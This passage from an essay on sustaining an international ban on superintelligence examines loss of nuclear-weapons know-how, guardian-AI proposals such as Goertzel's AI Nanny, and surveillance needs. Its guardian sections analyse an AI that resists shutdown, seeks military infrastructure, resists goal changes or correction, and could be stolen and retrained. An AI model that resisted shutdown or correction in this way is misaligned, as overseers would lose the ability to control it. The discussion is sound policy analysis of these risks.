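| Soviet Union | 4 (1945–49) | A detailed description from a spy, but no experienced designers |
| Britain | 5 (1947–52) | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
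| France | 5 (1955–60) | No experienced designers |
| China | About 9 (1955–64) | Soviet training and some data, but no experienced designers |

The Soviet Union tried to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, using a diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later said that his scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain also tried to copy it, and its Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs, wrote a manual from memory. They could list the parts clearly but often did not know how to make them. The British team never managed to cast the explosive lenses to exactly the right shape, so it filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

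Iraq bought furnaces, specialised cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but after some fifteen years it had neither a nuclear bomb nor a finished design for one. A shortage of skilled people held it back, as did an Israeli air strike on its reactor.

These durations don't measure tacit knowledge alone. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took huge factories, and some programmes were better funded and more urgent than others. The hydrogen bomb also fits the argument less well, because three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had.

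### What the designers said

By the late 1980s, American nuclear weapon designers had the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that this was not enough. One said the programs explained at best 95% of the physical phenomena and sometimes only 50%. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the power of the test explosion came within 25% of it.

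They filled the gap with judgement, which they had learned by working beside older colleagues and seeing their own predictions fail. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not. New recruits with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers.

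Many of these people had a reason to exaggerate the need for judgement, because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

A gap of about two generations matters because after a shorter one, people who did the work are still alive to ask. Twenty years after the last design, a government could bring designers out of retirement. After fifty years, hardly anyone alive would have learned from someone who had done the work, and the surviving documents would leave out whatever their writers had thought too obvious or trivial to record.

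The United States once lost some of the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. Factories stopped making it around 1989. When engineers tried to restart production about a decade later, they had few records and few experienced staff, and the new material did not work properly. They eventually discovered that the original had contained an impurity that nobody had known was essential, and that modern purification removed it. They succeeded in recovering the process, but it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

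### How much a determined government can recover

MacKenzie and Spinardi set out three limits to their argument. People now know that a nuclear weapon is possible, which makes it easier to persist after failures. Related skills survive in other industries, such as nuclear power and the manufacture of anti-tank weapons. Every well-documented programme sought a sophisticated arsenal, so a group content with one crude bomb might need much less skill. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the article, they conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

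The Nth Country Experiment, run in the United States in the 1960s, partly supports that concession. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked whether they could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. When the physicists wanted to test a component, they described the test in writing. An intermediary took the description to experienced weapons scientists, who worked out what the result would have been and sent it back. By 1967 the physicists had a detailed design for a plutonium bomb, and the laboratory judged that it would probably have worked.

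The experiment showed that secrecy about the basic design was weak protection, since a few capable people could work it out in about three years. It did not show that they could have built the bomb, because nobody cast the explosives or machined the plutonium, the steps where the Soviet and British programmes had struggled. The written answers also spared the physicists from learning to run difficult experiments and gave them the benefit of other people's experience. The result therefore fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument better than it first appears.

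Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, raised a different objection in 2007. He found that weapons know-how there was spread across many specialties rather than held only by a small circle of designers. It also changed form under stockpile stewardship, the American programme that has maintained old warheads without nuclear tests since the 1990s. On this account, an organisation can lose one kind of skill while building another that does part of the same job, so counting retired designers overstates the loss.

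Stockpile stewardship also shows how much a government will pay to preserve its knowledge of nuclear weapons. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* puts the programme's cost at $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion later. The money paid for a giant laser and other machines that let scientists study parts of a nuclear explosion without setting one off. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described an archive where weapons scientists were recording their know-how for fear it would otherwise disappear.

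Even so, the laboratories lost some experience. Ten years later the official in charge of them said that the staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. Gusterson (2005) described design teams so unsure of ageing warheads that replacing one glue with another could alarm them. Time has since reported that the United States is returning to weapons production after three decades, and that about $5 billion has gone into overhauling the facilities at Los Alamos. The long break made the return slow and expensive even though the country had kept its laboratories open, and closing them would presumably have made it much harder.

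### Dismantling more than the expertise

Forgetting how to build weapons is only one part of making disarmament last. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear arsenal as the product of a large system with four kinds of parts: materials, skills, institutions, and the shared meanings that make people think the weapons are worth having. This system starts to deteriorate unless a government keeps funding, staffing and justifying it. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the links between the parts break and the parts disappear.

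Ritchie borrows a distinction from earlier research between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but everything needed to resume stays in place. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the skilled people have left or died, and what remains no longer fits together. He thinks no process can guarantee that a determined state will never rearm, so the practical aim is to make rearming difficult enough.

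His main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers, and the laboratories lost experienced staff, although nobody had decided to disarm. The government noticed the decline and acted before it became severe. A government that had signed an AI ban might also act to preserve its expertise, either secretly or openly under the label of defensive research, if it feared that its rivals were keeping theirs.

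By this standard, the MIRI draft agreement would produce only a weak decline. It leaves chips, chip factories and most AI companies in operation, and acts mainly on the skills, one of Ritchie's four parts. Ritchie also notes that a state with a civil nuclear industry is better placed to rearm than one without. A large legal AI industry would give a state a similar advantage.

### The research ban in the MIRI draft

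Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research, and Article IX covers how to check that researchers comply. The restrictions could later extend beyond deep learning, the method behind current AI, to other approaches if they began to look dangerous. Scher and colleagues want governments to avoid invasive checks where they can. If inspectors found an unapproved method in a permitted training run, that would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research.

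These articles are meant to stop people from learning more, a more modest goal than making them forget what they know. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, while millions of people have basic training in the field. The group of 5,000 seems small enough for the research ban to be enforceable, but it is a hundred times the number of good bomb designers the United States had in the late 1980s. AI researchers also move between companies often, so no single laboratory has skills that the others lack entirely.

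Millions of people would keep practising machine learning under a ban on advanced AI. Universities would still teach it for medicine, translation and self-driving cars, which use many of the same methods as general-purpose models. This legal work would keep much of the relevant skill alive, much as the nuclear power industry would after nuclear disarmament.

A ban that began in 2027 would have to last well into the second half of the century to outlive the people with the relevant skills. A researcher who was 30 when it began would be 63 in 2060 and could still teach others. Until then, the skills would fade mainly through lack of practice.

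### What is written down and what is not

The knowledge least likely to be lost is what developers have already published. Thousands of papers describe how language models work, and anyone can download code that trains one. Released model weights preserve more than any document about the nuclear bomb could, because people with the right skills still have to build a device from a blueprint, whereas anyone who copies a file of weights has a working model. It is therefore no longer possible to uninvent the kinds of models that people have released.

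Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has the complete know-how for one. A ban would also preserve an advantage that nuclear disarmers lost at Hiroshima, which is that nobody has proved the technology is possible. But the rapid improvement of AI over the past decade strongly suggests that it is, and a government convinced by this would not need proof. The knowledge that people could lose under a ban is the experience they have gained so far of working at the largest scale.

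Training a leading model takes much more than running published code. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. Engineers have to keep such a run going, recognise when the model has stopped learning properly, and decide whether to continue or go back to a saved version. They also choose the mixture of training text and many settings that are too expensive to test at full size. Companies keep much of this secret, and some of it is probably the kind of judgement the bomb designers described.

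But it seems easier to acquire than the bomb designers' judgement. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, took less than two years to release R1, a model close to the best American ones. Its parent, a hedge fund, already had machine-learning experience and a large stock of chips, but DeepSeek did not need a team of veterans from the American laboratories. One reason may be that an AI engineer can run hundreds of small experiments in a week and measure each in detail, whereas a bomb designer might wait years for a test that destroyed the instruments.

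The MIRI draft would also preserve some of this experience, because it allows supervised training runs that use up to about a quarter of R1's training compute. Engineers would lose practice with the largest clusters and any banned techniques, but they would still train models of a size that was close to the frontier not long ago.

Know-how is probably easiest to lose in chip fabrication. A leading factory carries out more than a thousand steps on each wafer, and a slight error in one of them can ruin the product. Under Intel's longstanding Copy Exactly policy, a new factory reproduces even details that seem irrelevant, because engineers cannot be sure which ones matter. TSMC had all the relevant documents when it built a factory in Arizona, but in 2023 it postponed production by a year, citing a shortage of workers with the right expertise, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan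 to help.

If the world closed its advanced chip factories for fifty years, a state that wanted AI chips would almost have to reinvent the process of making them. It would also need lithography machines, which depend on the tacit knowledge of their makers and suppliers. But the same factories make processors for phones and laptops, so this knowledge would be lost only if governments gave up the most advanced chips for every purpose. Even then, older factories would still employ people with related skills, which would make the recovery faster. The MIRI draft keeps the factories running under supervision, so it would preserve the know-how that is easiest to lose.

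### When a model holds the know-how

MacKenzie and Spinardi assume that tacit knowledge exists only in people and is lost when they die. AI systems weaken that assumption. A model's abilities are rather like tacit knowledge, because they are stored in billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret, not in written rules. But anyone with the file can copy them exactly, and a model trained in 2026 could do the same work in 2060 on any computer able to run it.

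Such a model could also teach. Collins found that laser builders learned by talking with people who had succeeded, because they could ask about their specific problem. A model can answer such questions about a failed training run, but it can pass on only what its training data contained, which excludes tricks that engineers never wrote down. However, companies increasingly use AI systems to write code and run experiments, and the records of that work may capture habits that no engineer thought to describe.

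The best evidence on whether AI lowers tacit-knowledge barriers comes from biology, and it is mixed. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, consists of troubleshooting questions of the kind virologists normally learn to answer at the bench. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. But answering questions is easier than doing the work, and a randomised trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks; some could use AI models, and others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

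The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. AI development is also easier for a model to help with than virology, because most of it takes place on a computer and requires no manual skill. The model can read the code, see the error and make the change itself. In OpenAI's PaperBench, another test from April 2025, AI systems tried to reproduce recent machine-learning papers without the original code, which is close to what Collins's question is about. The best system earned 21% of the available marks. People with doctoral training in machine learning earned 41% on a few of the papers after 48 hours of work. The human score suggests that the papers left a good deal out, or that 48 hours was too short. Models have since become much better at this sort of work, so the AI score is now mainly useful as a starting point.

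This kind of help should be less useful in chip fabrication, for the same reason it was less useful in virology. A model can help diagnose why a wafer failed, but someone still has to build and adjust the machines.

An earlier ban would leave less know-how in models. A system able to automate much of AI research would keep that know-how from being lost, since anyone with a copy could restart the field without recruiting experts. Governments could order companies to destroy their most capable unreleased models when the ban began, but would struggle to prove that no copy survived. A copy would also become less useful with age, because a model from 2026 would contain nothing about the chips and software of 2050 until someone supplied the manuals.

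### The experts a ban has to keep

If a ban made everyone forget how to build advanced AI, there would soon be no experts left to recognise prohibited research, adjust the compute limits or judge when it was safe to resume development.

Experience with nuclear testing suggests that AI inspectors cannot stay competent just by reading. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing in 1958. Over the next three years, some senior American designers left, and those who remained grew more confident in their computer programs, as older staff later told MacKenzie and Spinardi. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many warheads already in service. Inspectors who had never trained a large model might likewise trust an old formula to predict what a given amount of compute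 could produce.

The obvious remedy is to let the technical body train some models, under guard and with staff from both the United States and China. It would also have to take on young researchers every few years and let them do real work, because they would not learn judgement from an archive. A few hundred people might be enough, compared with the 5,000 now at the leading companies. Both governments would know who they were.

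Those few hundred would become more dangerous as everyone else forgot. A government planning to leave the ban would want to hire them, and those on loan from its own laboratories could return to them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they would not sell their skills abroad. The technical body could pay its staff well for life and divide the most sensitive work so that nobody learned all of it. But a team whose members each knew one piece would be worse at recognising a violation that combined several, and a government that recruited enough of them could still put the pieces together.

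## Could an advanced AI be built to prevent superintelligence permanently?

A guardian AI is a proposed advanced AI that would stop anyone from creating superintelligence, both by watching for violations and by intervening. It would depend much less than a human-run ban on experts, who can retire or change sides, and on the governments that pay them, which can lose interest. Elections could not remove it, and if it worked, neither the United States nor China could veto its decisions. But it would have to be powerful enough to overrule both governments, and building it might require the research that the ban prohibits.

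### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In the best-known proposal, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes a machine that would delay the Singularity while people work out how to go through it safely. The Singularity is the point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict the outcome.

The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, though "not too dramatically so". Goertzel suggests a gap like the one between humans and apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings. It would choose the actions it calculated would best serve a fixed list of goals.

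Some of those goals require the Nanny to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It also has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It must keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals, and it must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

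Goertzel calls a machine as far above humans as humans are above apes "mildly superhuman", but it would be a superintelligence by the MIRI draft's definition.

His case for building it rests on five premises. First, nobody can halt the advance of technology in practice. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources. Third, people also become less able to monitor these groups as it advances. Fourth, a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

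Goertzel disagrees with supporters of a ban on the first premise. He expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would take advantage of this rather than stop too. His Nanny is therefore a substitute for a ban that he thinks governments could not sustain. Someone who thinks treaties and chip controls would work for twenty years but not for a hundred might still want an AI guardian to take over from them.

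### Temporary, conditional and permanent guardians

Goertzel's 2011 AI Nanny is temporary. He chose the name because a nanny leaves when the children grow up. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity "eternally", as one way humanity might deliberately give up on building much smarter machines. The online forum LessWrong lists a third possibility in its encyclopedia of AI terms, a guardian that steps aside when stated conditions are met.

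A fixed date could be too late or too early. If researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel answers that people would be living well in the meantime and should be patient. It would be worse if nobody had learned how by the deadline, because the Nanny would still be programmed to hand the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel suggests relaunching it for another couple of centuries, but a machine with a strong inhibition against changing its goals might refuse the extension.

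A conditional guardian avoids the arbitrary date, but someone has to judge whether the conditions hold. If the guardian judges, it might accept a persuasive but mistaken safety argument, or never accept any argument. A permanent guardian would not have to make this judgement, so it is the simplest to specify, but it is also the worst option if the ban turns out to be a mistake.

### Narrower guardians

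In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a "gatekeeper", which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises as a superintelligent AI that interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. People would have plenty of robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress would be "forever stymied". The gatekeeper has fewer duties than Goertzel's Nanny, but it is explicitly a superintelligence and never hands over control. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human-run surveillance state achieves a similar result without a superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research.

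Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, instead consider less intelligent guardians. They distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which keep every AI on Earth from being dangerous. A guardian is a global solution, and they describe four levels of guardian. The table adds Tegmark's gatekeeper and addresses whether an AI ban like the MIRI draft would need an exception for each.

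| Guardian | Intelligence | Would the ban need an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance network that enforces a ban on self-improving AI | Low | No |
| Large model built by an international project | Wide knowledge, limited reasoning | Probably, for the training run |
| "AI police", a network of narrow AIs | Narrow | Probably not |
| Goertzel's Nanny | Well above human | Yes |
| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Superintelligent | Yes |

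The surveillance network and the AI police would resemble the monitoring systems that inspectors might use anyway. They would be guardians only if they could also act on what they detect. If officials decide how to act on each warning, the system will last only as long as they keep responding. If the system acts alone, a false alarm could lead it to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, before anyone checks the warning.

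The international model is a compromise. Turchin and colleagues imagine a system that relies more on a huge store of data and recorded solutions than on flexible reasoning. Its many opaque neural networks would make it hard for the system to improve itself, and its size would prevent it from escaping onto the internet. These features might work for a while, but inspectors would also struggle to understand the opaque networks, and even if the system is too large to copy in 2030, copying it may be easy by 2050.

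They also mention making an uploaded human (a person's mind running on fast computers) an "AI king" whose main duty would be to prevent other AIs. An upload would start with human values, but they acknowledge that the idea is politically and morally controversial.

### Would a guardian rule the world?

The strongest of these guardians would be examples of a singleton, a broader concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

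A singleton does not have to use all its powers. Bostrom suggests that a machine might enforce a few background rules so quietly that people would hardly notice it in daily life, much like Tegmark's gatekeeper. But even if its designers give it a narrow purpose, a machine that can stop the American and Chinese governments from building superintelligence can probably stop them from doing most other things.

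A singleton can end arms races, which no treaty can guarantee. The main risk is that it turns out badly. When a country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its citizens can learn from better-run countries what to change. None of these remedies is available if the bad decision-maker governs everyone. Bostrom thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it prevent any challenge from within.

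### The argument that an AI institution could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that such permanence is possible. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of its example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The AGI need not be superintelligent. The paper defines it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

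The institution first has to preserve its goal exactly. A written rule cannot settle every case its drafters did not foresee, as Japan found with Article 9. The institution could instead store a whole AI mind that had spent a long time learning what the goal meant. If someone in 2090 built a thinking machine out of living brain cells, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask it whether the ban covered the machine.

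Computers can protect such an AI from data corruption by storing several copies and using the majority value for each digit. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error in a given digit before the next check. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents a single earthquake or fire from destroying several at once.

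The institution must then carry out the goal competently. AI systems would do all the essential work, so the institution would not depend on people with their own ambitions. But a working system has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals, as it does in people. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting systems often to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise the others. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind and give each the same evidence in a different order. If the order changed the verdict, something other than the goal would be influencing the decision.

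Some arguments might still corrupt every copy of an AI that heard them. The institution could then keep its systems from hearing those arguments or, in the extreme case, stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would want to go that far.

Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Here the researchers assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Loyal AI systems could outnumber and watch any human opponents. The main exception is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger, but the researchers think an encounter is probably billions of years away.

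### What usually ends regimes

Governments have often tried to last forever and failed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of failure would not apply.

**Ageing and death.** When a ruler dies, the successor may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems do not age, and their copies would survive an accident or assassination. However, ageing may matter less than Caplan suggests, since one analysis found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without it.

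**Revolt.** Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. AI systems aligned with the institution would do neither, so a revolt would have to defeat a much stronger force without their help.

Technology has often changed people's values and beliefs. Farming favoured hierarchy, for example, and printing helped Protestantism spread. New ideas could still win over the public, but the public would no longer supply the institution's soldiers and officials. If the institution were already dominant, it could also stop any group that benefited from a new technology from overpowering it.

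Foreign conquest can end a regime, as it ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. A worldwide institution would have no foreign enemies unless people had settled in space beyond its reach.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would build one. They do not claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They also do not claim that choices made soon will necessarily decide the long-term future, since perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could not later change. But they think extreme stability might arise by default, without great effort, if people stopped ageing and could easily align AI with any goal.

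They consider the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about execution, because they cannot rule out every way a system's goals might drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could avoid change by giving up growth and innovation.

A ban lasting until 2100 would need only a tiny fraction of that stability. Asteroids would hardly matter, and frequent resets might be enough to control drift. But Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution starts out aligned and dominant, the two conditions a guardian's builders would find hardest to meet.

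### Does a safe guardian need solved alignment?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that later became MIRI, made the central objection to Goertzel's proposal. According to LessWrong, they argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interests. If so, anyone who could build a safe Nanny could build a safe superintelligence instead. Turchin and colleagues agree that Goertzel's version would be as hard to control as any other strong AI.

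The guardian would need to know a great deal about human values, even though its task is limited and should be easier to specify than everything people value. The instruction "prevent superintelligence" is dangerous on its own, because a machine could carry it out by destroying the world's electricity supply or killing everyone able to build one. The designers would have to add limits. Goertzel's Nanny, for example, is forbidden to do anything a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it, so it would have to predict what billions of people would think about plans they had never heard of.

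Finnveden and colleagues offer a better version of the reply, arguing that lock-in requires solving only a fairly simple version of the alignment problem. The AI would need to be only human-level, and it would not have to match unsafe rivals because the institution could forbid them. Its designers could therefore use slow and expensive methods to check it. Its goals could also be slightly wrong. A system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge borderline cases and still be useful, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation and seldom interfered with normal life.

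These simplifications are real, but they would help a guardian less than they would help Finnveden and colleagues' institution. A guardian cannot forbid unsafe rivals until it is in charge, and before then its builders might have to compete with them. A ban on superintelligence also leaves less room for error than most weapons bans, because a single missed project could be fatal and a borderline case might be a system one step short of superintelligence.

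A system may also fail to adopt a well-specified task. When Goertzel answered the objection that turning an AGI into a Nanny would be too hard, he had in mind designs such as OpenCog, in which engineers write the goals explicitly. He admitted that it might be much harder with a system whose designers understood its workings poorly, such as a close copy of the human brain. Today's leading models are more like the brain copy. Their goals, if any, come from training, and engineers cannot read them in the weights. This weakens his premise that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence.

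Goertzel also dismissed too quickly the argument that AI systems would tend to seek power. He replied that this applies mainly to an AI competing with equals, and the Nanny would have none. But the Nanny could not do its job if someone turned it off, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown even without rivals. Turchin and colleagues expect any first dominant AI to seek military infrastructure, partly to stop people and governments from switching it off.

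A limited guardian must therefore be capable enough to find and stop illegal projects, but not so capable that people lose control of it. Turchin and colleagues call the course between these limits a "Goldilocks' path", and nobody knows whether one exists. Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, but the people it supervised would have AI systems of their own, perhaps just below the legal limit. As those systems improved, the guardian would need to improve too. Alignment research could raise the level of capability that people can control, but if it made superintelligence controllable, there would be much less reason to build the guardian.

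A newer proposal might help people control a more capable guardian. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. If the risk was too high, it would block the action. It could check powerful AI agents, so in principle it could check a guardian. It could not replace the guardian, because it works only on systems whose owners have installed it, and someone building a superintelligence in secret would not install it.

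The checks would have to be extremely reliable. A guardian that took 1,000 consequential actions a day would take about 11 million in thirty years. If each action had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be almost certain. If the chance per action were one in a billion, the chance over the thirty years would be about 1%.

### Breaking the ban to enforce it

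The MIRI draft would prohibit the research and training needed to build an advanced guardian AI. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for some larger training runs, but building a guardian would require an exception for what might be the most general and capable system ever trained.

That exception would create the most dangerous AI project in the world, because it would bring together the best remaining experts, a large cluster of chips and a model powerful enough to overrule governments. A thief or a host government could copy the model's weights and retrain it to follow different goals, which would probably take far less computing power than training a new model. The ban might lengthen breakout time to several years everywhere else but leave it at a few weeks in the guardian's own laboratory.

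Building the guardian before the ban would avoid the legal problem, but its designers would be working during a race, with little time for safety. Waiting until researchers had solved alignment would be much safer. By then a conditional ban like MIRI's might be ready to lapse, but a guardian could still be useful, because somebody careless could build an unsafe superintelligence even after researchers had learned how to build a safe one. It therefore makes more sense to use a guardian to replace a conditional ban than to enforce it.

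### The race to build it first

Goertzel saw two ways to install a Nanny. One party could do it without asking the others, or the most powerful governments could do it together.

Turchin and colleagues warn that the first way could start a war. An American AI built to stop all others would have to stop China's, which China could regard as an act of war. China would have reason to attack before the guardian was ready, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Turchin and colleagues compare the danger to the strategist Herman Kahn's warning that a doomsday machine, a bomb able to kill all of humanity, might provoke other states more than a nuclear attack would. Even announcing the plan could attract foreign intelligence services.

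To outsiders, a national guardian project would look the same as an attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence. Other parties to the MIRI treaty could invoke its article on Protective Actions and attack the project. They might also suspect that the builders had added a secret override to make the guardian obey only them. Goertzel's first answer is that the builders would not dare, because others might capture and torture them for the password. That risk would not deter engineers protected by a major army. His other suggestion, open development through an international and democratic process, is more convincing.

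Turchin and colleagues think that a joint Nanny might need a world government, which is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions. They can imagine countries giving up that much sovereignty after a visible disaster, such as a computer virus that used narrow AI to wreck infrastructure around the world.

Finnveden and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They suggest that states with different values could design AI systems to embody a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. For an AI ban, this would solve a problem that the MIRI draft leaves open, since neither the United States nor China could later abandon the agreement or veto action against itself. The two governments would need to cooperate closely for perhaps ten years instead of indefinitely. But during that time, both would have staff inside the project who could copy the work, and both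 would know that the last few months were their final chance to do so.

### Resisting tampering and accepting correction

A guardian AI has to resist people who want to disable it, including future governments, but it also has to let people correct it if its designers made a mistake. It might confuse attempts to disable it with attempts to correct it, because both involve people trying to change what it does.

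Goertzel gives the Nanny an inhibition against changing its goals, which protects it from tampering, and a duty to be open-minded when people argue that it has misinterpreted those goals. He concedes that it might misinterpret this duty too. The duty also covers only misinterpretation, so if the Nanny understood its goals perfectly and the goals were wrong, it would have no instruction to change them. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the objection that people might notice a fatal flaw soon after switching the Nanny on and be unable to undo the mistake.

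Goertzel's rule about majorities might provide another way to end the ban. Suppose that after fifty years, 80% of people want to build a superintelligence. A strong majority would oppose blocking the project, so the Nanny should allow it. But a superintelligence would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its goals, so the Nanny should also prevent it. Goertzel does not say which goal would take priority. If the majority rule did, the ban would last only until a strong majority opposed it, much like a constitutional provision that a supermajority can amend.

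Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is probably the best arrangement, but it has the same problems as earlier forms of entrenchment. Someone must decide who votes, how large a majority is enough and how often to hold votes. The guardian would also have to judge whether a vote was free, as Palau's Supreme Court did with the Compact, and no higher authority could overrule it.

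Governments could begin more cautiously. Goertzel thinks it would be important to see how a Nanny behaved before giving it too much power, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become more stable in stages, perhaps planning for only a few decades at first. For example, a guardian might run on chips with expiring licences and stop unless several states renewed them. Its operators could correct it between licences, unless it had learned to defeat the chip controls. But governments could end the ban by declining to renew the licences, so the guardian would last only as long as they agreed to keep it.

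## How much surveillance and central power would a lasting ban need?

How much surveillance and central power a lasting ban would need depends mostly on how much hardware it takes to build a dangerous AI system. If it takes thousands of chips in a conspicuous building, a body like the nuclear inspectorate could enforce the ban. It would need far less power than a guardian AI, which would hold more than any government. If a laptop is enough, enforcers would have to watch everyone who owns one, which could require a police state.

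### What inspectors would have to watch

| Target | People observed | Information collected | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and large data centres | Chipmakers, cloud companies, government computing sites | Chip registers and transfers, power use, declared jobs, training code | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections |
| Small clusters | Universities, smaller firms, chip dealers and repairers | Sales records, site searches, informers' reports | Policing of smuggling |
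| Researchers and publications | Thousands to tens of thousands of specialists | Jobs, interviews, unpublished findings | Nuclear secrecy |
| Personal computers | Anyone who owns one | Programs people run, perhaps everything on the screen | None on this scale in a democracy |

The MIRI draft concentrates on chip factories and large data centres. States would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved an AI chip, and owners could not destroy even a broken one without supervision. Some American industries already face comparable oversight. Every commercial nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are present. Most people would notice little of the monitoring the draft proposes. The main threat to their privacy is that inspectors could read the training data for larger runs, which might include medical or bank records.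 The draft allows only supervised access to such data and requires a log of who has seen it.

Small clusters become the main concern once a project no longer needs a large building, either because better algorithms need fewer chips or because developers have learned to train one model across many sites. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power data as no help in finding clusters of 100 H100-equivalents. Police would rely on compulsory reporting, searches, interviews, sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers, and monitoring of the black market, including repair shops. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Their timetable for registering clusters allows about 100 days for clusters of 100, runs into the second year for clusters of 16, and lists "Never" for single chips.

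Governments would watch researchers from the start, because new methods could make small computing clusters dangerous. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. States would also have to stop people from publishing or teaching banned methods. These controls could extend well beyond the 5,000 or so researchers at leading AI companies, since roughly 70,000 people attend the top conferences. If an approach to AI based on brain scans or simulated evolution looked promising, the same controls could also cover neuroscientists and biologists.

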